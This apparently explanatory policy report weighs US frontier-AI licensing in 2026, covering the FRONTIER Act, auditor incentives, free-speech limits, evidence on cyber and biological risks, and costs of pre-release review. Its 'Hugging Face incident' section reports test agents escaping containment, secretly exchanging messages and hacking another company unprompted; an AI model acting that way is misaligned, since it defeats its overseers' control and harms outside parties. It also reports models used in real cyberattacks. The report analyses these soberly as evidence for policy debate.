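Ball described the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had just drafted, as very close to his own idea. Obernolte's office released the 269-page draft for public comment on 4 June (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor certified by CAISI. The draft also covered the workforce, education and research. Within ten days it had drawn opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

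On 23 July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball held a fellowship in 2025, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. The bill has three levels of duty, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
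|---|---|
| Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a risk report with each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance |
| Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the safeguards are adequate |

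Unlike the 2025 paper, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes audits compulsory and does not shield developers from liability. It also keeps the kind of computing threshold that Ball distrusts, and it allows a new under secretary of commerce to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. If the computing needed for dangerous abilities falls at the rate Ball describes, the law could stop covering models that have them.

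The bill also contains a veto, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the secretary would apparently have to show that the risk exists now, not that an attack is about to happen. That avoids the main weakness of the draft Anthropic circulated in October.

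The bill would bar the federal government from using any other power to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls for that reason, though it might still have used them by giving a different one, such as keeping a valuable technology away from foreigners.

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

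### Auditors and their clients

An auditor has a reason to report favourable results if its client can replace it. For the annual compliance check, the FRONTIER Act bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars any payment that depends on the result. But an auditor that earns $20 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years has $200 million at stake, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. The bill leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for the largest companies' licensed auditors to the under secretary.

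There is good evidence that this problem is real and that better rules can reduce it. Around 2010, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just inside the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let the under secretary order a new assessment to validate an earlier one, and it would have licensed auditors send their reports to the government and the company at the same time. But developers would still choose their own auditors. Assigning auditors at random, as Anthropic suggested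 in June, would go further, but it would require more than a handful of qualified firms.

Ball's plan has another weakness, which he calls a legitimate criticism. An auditor that only checks whether a company follows its own framework will approve a company that promises little and keeps its promise. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that auditors inside several companies would gradually learn which practices should become common rules. That is a reasonable way to improve standards over several years, but Ball himself says there isn't much time.

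The FRONTIER Act addresses this by having government set minimum requirements for every framework and licensed auditors judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This could be very permissive. The model in the earlier example, with $10 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, would pass easily. On a simple calculation, it would still pass if the chance were 9%, a higher risk of disaster than most people would accept to board an aircraft.

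The scheme in the 2025 paper is meant to stop auditors from competing to be lenient, the danger Bullock saw in Anthropic's leaked draft. If an auditor overlooks serious failings at one company, the government can revoke the auditor's licence, and every company it certified loses its immunity from lawsuits. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients. Ball calls this "a blunt instrument", and officials may hesitate to use it, especially against the largest auditor. If one auditor served most of the industry, revoking its licence would punish several companies that had done nothing wrong.

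The paper proposes further safeguards for the auditors' independence. Auditors might have to sell any shares in AI companies, keep people who had recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limit the proportion of such people on their staff. Strict limits on hiring would make auditors more independent but could leave them short of expertise. The licensing commission would review each auditor periodically, but Congress would not give the commission broad power to write rules.

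Lawsuits would put little pressure on auditors under the FRONTIER Act. A licensed auditor would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection of this kind, few firms would risk auditing a product that might cause damage worth many times their assets. But with it, an auditor's main incentive to be careful would be the fear of losing its licence.

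### Arbitrary power

Some opponents of licensing worry less about the quality of the examiner than about how a government would use the power. Noble and McSherry (2026) make this case in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to kill people autonomously or to spy on Americans, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The label effectively barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic until a court suspended the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. The EFF considers the label unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public stand.

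The EFF is less certain about the June export controls, which it says may have been either another punishment or a misguided security measure. Its main evidence of unfairness is that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary testing. It also thinks that Anthropic and the government both exaggerated the danger of Mythos, so it is closer to Sacks on that question than Ball is. But it accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might eventually justify limited rules, provided they are rational and evenhanded.

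Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, have opposed an "FDA for AI" and blame Anthropic for stirring up panic. But they argued in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* that the June directive was worse than the agency they had feared. A company can plan around a slow agency with known rules. If officials can withdraw a product without explanation, they wrote, developers will hold back new models because they cannot tell what might provoke the next order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a similar complaint about a directive that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without published criteria or notice.

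Thierer and Chilson want Congress to pass a law with clear standards and civilian control, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wants legislation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that Amodei had asked for safeguards against political favouritism just before the directive arrived. The objection to arbitrary power is therefore at least as strong an argument for legislation as it is against licensing. A hostile official could still find a pretext under a statute, but would have to defend it before a judge.

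### Whether a licence would restrain speech

The First Amendment could be a more fundamental obstacle. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government forbids expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence first looks like a prior restraint on publishing.

The EFF relies on its victories against encryption controls in the 1990s, when publishing encryption software online could require an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled for a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The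 court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may have more room to regulate what code does.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows where that second point can lead. The court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A government defending a licence for AI models would make the same argument about a model that helps people break into computers. It could add that a programmer can read source code, whereas a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation.

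The answer may depend on how a developer releases its model. A university group that publishes an open-weight model for other researchers to study is in much the same position as Bernstein. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, has a weaker claim to be publishing, though its customers could argue that they have a right to receive what the model writes. Export law already makes a similar distinction by exempting widely disseminated software, an exception that an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog traces to First Amendment values. The essay also expresses doubt that giving someone access to a model is an export.

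Even a prior restraint can survive in court if the procedure is strict enough. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a judge. A short statutory review with a right of appeal would come much closer to meeting those conditions than the directive of 12 June. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could be vulnerable because, for up to 45 days, a developer could challenge the law's constitutionality but could not ask a court to decide whether the evidence justified the order.

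## Evidence on the dangers of current models

Sacks calls the alarm about AI a panic, and Trump calls it a hoax. Their denials partly concern existing models, which researchers have examined in some detail. There have been many tests of what models can do under conditions the testers chose, and several serious incidents in which a model did damage, or helped someone do it, outside a test. But nobody has publicly traced a large-scale harm, such as an epidemic or hospitals across a country losing their computers at once, to a frontier model.

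The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The largest biological experiment used models from the summer of 2025, and the best public tests of Mythos date from April and May 2026. Developers have since released stronger models. Reassuring results may therefore no longer hold, but alarming ones probably still do unless safeguards have improved.

### Cyberattacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

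A real break-in requires many such steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network with 32 steps between the first reconnaissance and a complete takeover, which it estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos finished in six of ten attempts, though with so few attempts, chance alone could explain the increase. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

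The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone gave it network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The journalist Tom Quinn took this to mean that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled. That is fair for a large bank, but many clinics, schools and town councils, like the simulated networks, have nobody watching closely for intruders.

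Records of software flaws give a rough idea of whether attackers or defenders have gained, which test scores don't show. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

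The share of flaws that attackers exploit held steady while the total number of flaws doubled, so the number exploited also doubled. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of this year's flaws, against fewer than 700 of last year's. If AI had only added flaws that nobody bothers to attack, the number exploited would have stayed level and the share would have halved. The steady share gives the sceptics some support, because AI seems to be finding more flaws without making the average flaw more dangerous. The count also doesn't show whether the attackers used AI, and it treats a flaw in an obscure program the same as one that lets criminals into thousands of companies.

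Defenders benefit from a discovery only when someone repairs the flaw. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) described a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can repair a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Some of the reported flaws may also have been too minor to act on. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

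Large companies can fix security flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

The best-documented attacks with AI predate Mythos. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, some of them above $500,000. That November it reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The group got into a small number of its targets, but Claude invented some of its findings, which slowed the attackers down. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and they make its product look powerful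 and the company look vigilant. They still show that AI was doing much of the work in real attacks before models reached Mythos's level.

On this evidence, well-staffed defenders have benefited a good deal, while the maintainers of smaller projects have been sent more problems than they can deal with. Attackers are exploiting more flaws than before, but none of these figures measures the damage. The test results support Anthropic's description of what Mythos could do and do not fit Sacks's "boy who cried wolf" remark. The forecast that such models would overwhelm defenders has not come true so far.

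### Biology

The fear in biology is that a model could guide someone with no training through making a dangerous virus. Models certainly have the theoretical knowledge. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People with little background can also use that knowledge in computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 57 biology novices, of whom 47 had studied some other science or technical subject. Models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, made the novices 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison of such trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

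Growing cells is a different skill from answering questions about them, and few researchers have tested how much models help people in a physical laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried, with or without AI, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The group with AI tended to do better, but each group had only five people.

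The largest trial took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

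Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core steps, so the models made no measurable difference to the main result. They may have helped with growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet-only group to finish, so they overestimated both the novices and the models.

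This null result is weaker than it sounds because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning the models reduced success) to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not multiply novices' success by five, but little evidence that they had no effect.

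The trial is even weaker evidence about later models, because some of the failures came from bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One task began with a purely intellectual step, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. In the model group, 60 people reached this step, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 then succeeded at the bench, which suggested that practical skill was the main barrier. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

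Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, but 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan and the same 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is on the high side, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands.

Two recent publications disagree about how much the practical difficulty of laboratory work protects against misuse. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. In September the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work at SecureBio, reply in effect in *The Myth of the “Tacit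 Knowledge” Barrier* that an attacker doesn't need a researcher's judgement, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The projects in *LabBench* came from drug discovery and genomics, where the next step is often unknown, so low scores on it are weak evidence about how well the agents could help with a procedure that others have already worked out.

No completed trial on a scale close to Active Site's has yet tested 2026 models with novices in a real laboratory. Anthropic reported a written exercise with Mythos Preview in which 33 PhD-level biologists took part. Those with a model averaged 0.64 on the graders' scale, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The AI company Reflection ran a smaller exercise before releasing its model Beam. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of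 the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work and that its result is not statistically significant. The trial also compared one model with another, so it would show no uplift if both were equally dangerous.

Novices are only one group of possible attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can benefit more from good advice by pooling skills and equipment, while states gain relatively less because they start with more expertise. It warns against comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from laboratories. Automation may eventually make a novice's lack of practical skill matter less. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an outside test, using harmless organisms, of how much of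 a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can carry out by itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

People who worry about loss of control fear that an AI system will act against its developer's wishes and that the developer will be unable to stop it. Until 2026, most of the evidence came from artificial experiments. In July of that year, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test environment escaped and hacked Hugging Face over several days.

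*Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack the company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) describes the agents as trying to do well on a test.

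OpenAI paused parts of its training, as described earlier, and published a technical report in August. It also let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, work at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The researchers concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, though OpenAI had also disclosed earlier incidents during training and a compromise of its own systems. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would need much more, including complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved and try to reproduce their behaviour.

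The incident is evidence against Sacks's earlier reassurance that models did not set their own objectives. OpenAI's test gave the agents their final aim, but they chose to pursue it by breaking into another company. The incident is not evidence that they were seeking power or intended to resist being switched off. OpenAI regained control, and the accounts describe a break-in at one company, which is serious but far from a catastrophe.

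One incident also can't show how often serious escapes happen. If each run of a group of agents had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious escape, a company that made ten million runs a year should still expect about ten escapes. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual chance or the number of runs. In a personal post republished from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Axios reported that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to solve the problem.

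### Faster AI research

Sacks based his argument that no take-off was under way on models that the public could compare. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got a look at one company's unreleased models. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

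METR measured progress with an index that combines many test scores and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that rivals tune their models more closely to the tests.

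Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but the public cannot check METR's conclusions without the evidence.

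Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but put it at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's caution in public counts against the suggestion by Sacks and Marcus that it exaggerates how powerful its models are in order to impress investors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

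On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

OpenAI's figures describe tasks rather than overall progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI also reported 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day in its research organisation. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, whether or not they discovered anything.

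The company's November figures are more informative about results. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. A research project needs both kinds of work, so people still limit its pace even where the agents do well.

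It is hard to measure how much faster people work with AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that many programmers no longer wanted to take part in its experiment comparing work with and without AI, because they would have to do some tasks without it. Researchers have also tried to estimate the speedup from output. After Anthropic said that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that programming agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective work. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of his colleagues disagree with the result.

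In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons from METR's estimate instead. Better models come from better methods and more computing power. If AI has doubled overall progress without speeding up the growth of computing power, it must have made progress in methods two to three times as fast. If that progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, it rises with the square root of the work, so doubling it takes four times the work and tripling it takes nine. Because good ideas also become harder to find, she estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about ten, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain of about 12 times, but METR (2026) had found in May that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and its questions too coarse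 to show much.

None of this proves that a take-off has begun. In a take-off, the pace of research would keep rising, whereas research that runs steadily at twice its old pace produces a predictable two years of progress every year. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Sacks's reading was therefore defensible given what he could see in 2025, but the evidence from inside Anthropic now counts against it.

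### Results that would move each side

A laboratory trial with late-2026 models could change the debate about biological risk more than any written test. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, fewer than 50 people in each group would normally be enough to detect a fivefold rise, to 33%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 320 in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. A null result from a trial of that size, with safeguards switched off, should considerably reduce worry about novices, though not about trained biologists. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

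AISI plans to test whether models can carry out cyberattacks on networks with active defenders. If the best models keep failing, Sacks will have a better argument that ordinary security can cope. If they repeatedly succeed, he would find the results hard to dismiss, because AISI doesn't sell AI. The number of flaws exploited is more informative than the share exploited, and if that number fell while discoveries kept rising, it would suggest that defenders were winning. It would also suggest this if maintainers had fixed most of the recorded flaws instead of 4%.

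If another escape on the scale of July's happened after OpenAI introduced its new controls, it would suggest that developers cannot fix the problem just by tightening security. A long period without reported escapes would be reassuring only if outsiders had enough access to check that none had happened, since a laboratory might not publicise an escape that did no outside damage.

The next year of METR's index should help show whether a take-off is happening. If Anthropic's pace settles near twice its old rate or drops back, diminishing returns are probably limiting what AI can add. If several companies reach three or four times their old rates without a matching rise in computing, that would be strong evidence of the loop that Sacks said was not happening.

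## Evidence on what review before release costs

Sacks and Krishnan predicted that federal approval would slow down American AI companies. The events of summer 2026 were a first test of this, because the government interrupted or limited access to three frontier models and Anthropic later published its revenue for those months. The record for medicines and aircraft is much longer, since American companies have needed federal approval to sell them for decades.

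### Access lost in June and July

| Model | Restriction | Length | Customers with access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline from 12 June to 1 July | 19 days | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Offline from 12 June | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for other partners | None until 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview from 26 June to 9 July | 13 days | About 20 companies at first |

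Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", although the model had been out for only three days and the company did not say how many had used it. Customers could still use Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in late May, so most of them lost only an upgrade. The loss was more serious for people who defend software, since Mythos 5 was the strongest tool they had. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts had demanded that the government reverse its order.

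The 13-day figure for GPT-5.6 may overstate the delay, because OpenAI might have begun with a short preview anyway. However, Holmberg (2026) describes the launch as postponed in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. Politis reports in *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* that OpenAI was already widening the preview to other countries in the last days before the launch.

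Fable 5 was slightly harder to use after its return. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful while adding very little safety. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but the government has not published its own account.

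Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that Washington could cut off projects that relied on American AI. Nobody has quantified this harm. It would appear slowly, as foreign customers signed contracts with a second supplier in case they lost access to the first one again.

### Revenue and investment

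Before the suspension, Anthropic projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The company took in $11.6 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, even though its best model was offline for 18 of the quarter's 91 days.

The order could still have cost Anthropic a lot of money without showing up in those totals. At the start of June the company's revenue was about $137 million a day. If Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of that, and customers who went back to Opus 4.8, at half the price, spent half as much, Anthropic would have lost about $260 million over 19 days, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. A loss of that size would be hard to see in a quarter when revenue rose by 144%. The actual loss may be lower, because The Next Web's *Anthropic releases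 Claude Fable 5* notes that most subscribers were due to get the model at no extra cost until 22 June.

Growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, probably for reasons other than the suspension. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimates that revenue barely rose between July and September, after Fable 5 had returned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, does not mention the suspension and attributes the slowdown to stronger competition from OpenAI, unpopular versions of Opus, possible seasonal effects and Fable's data retention rule. Under that rule, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. The company said in June that the rule carried "real costs" with customers, so a precaution that Anthropic chose for itself may have cost it more than the government's order did. Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue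 by about $600 million between the two quarters.

Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that it might suffer "material revenue losses", but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) ties this phrase to Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using the company's models and to the Pentagon's supply chain label. Anthropic also said that controls like those in June could happen again and damage its reputation. A prospectus has to list whatever might go wrong, so these warnings are weak evidence that the company suffered much harm.

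The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, because investors might value AI companies less if the government could hold up their best products. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the effect in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). Its central estimate of Anthropic's value after listing stayed near $1.1 trillion, but its pessimistic estimate fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had expected. It was seeking a valuation of $1.5 to $2 trillion, according to media reports cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), compared with $965 billion in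 May.

Ball worried in June that restricted releases would weaken the case for building data centres, because nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved companies. By November, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It also kept releasing models. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September, 12 weeks after Fable 5. There is no public evidence of lasting harm to revenue or development, though both might have grown faster if the government had not intervened.

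### The cost of not knowing the rules

These results are limited evidence for either side about the effects of a licensing law. Under a statute, Anthropic would have known the standard in advance and sought approval before customers had built anything on the model, so a licence should be less disruptive than the June order. But a licence would apply to every covered release, and regulators would refuse some applications, whereas all three restrictions in 2026 were over within about three weeks. The companies involved were also among the richest in the industry, and a startup with one product and six months of cash might not have survived the same interruption.

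Executives have complained most about the lack of rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that executives at frontier companies told Politico the Trump administration's improvised approach was more damaging than anything Biden's had proposed. It was an awkward admission, because their industry had donated heavily to Trump for his promise to leave AI alone. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

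The average delay alone does not explain their preference. A developer with a one-in-five chance of losing a new model for 19 days should expect to lose about four days of sales, far fewer than in a compulsory 30-day review. But a company can schedule a launch around a known review, and customers may hesitate to depend on a product that could be withdrawn without warning. The argument for predictability is strongest if the review is short.

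### Ball's revenue window

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that delay cuts into a model's few most profitable months, but he gives no figures. The size of the loss depends heavily on whether rivals have to wait too. Suppose a model would earn $4 billion at a steady rate over the 120 days before a rival overtakes it, and very little afterward. If a review delays the model by 30 days and the rival still arrives on schedule, the developer loses a quarter of its return, or $1 billion.

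If the rival also has to wait 30 days, the developer still gets its full 120 days but receives the $4 billion a month later. At a cost of capital of 15% a year, that costs it about $50 million, a twentieth of what it would lose if it alone had to wait. Chinese developers would not have to wait, so the loss would lie between the two figures, depending on how closely they could compete.

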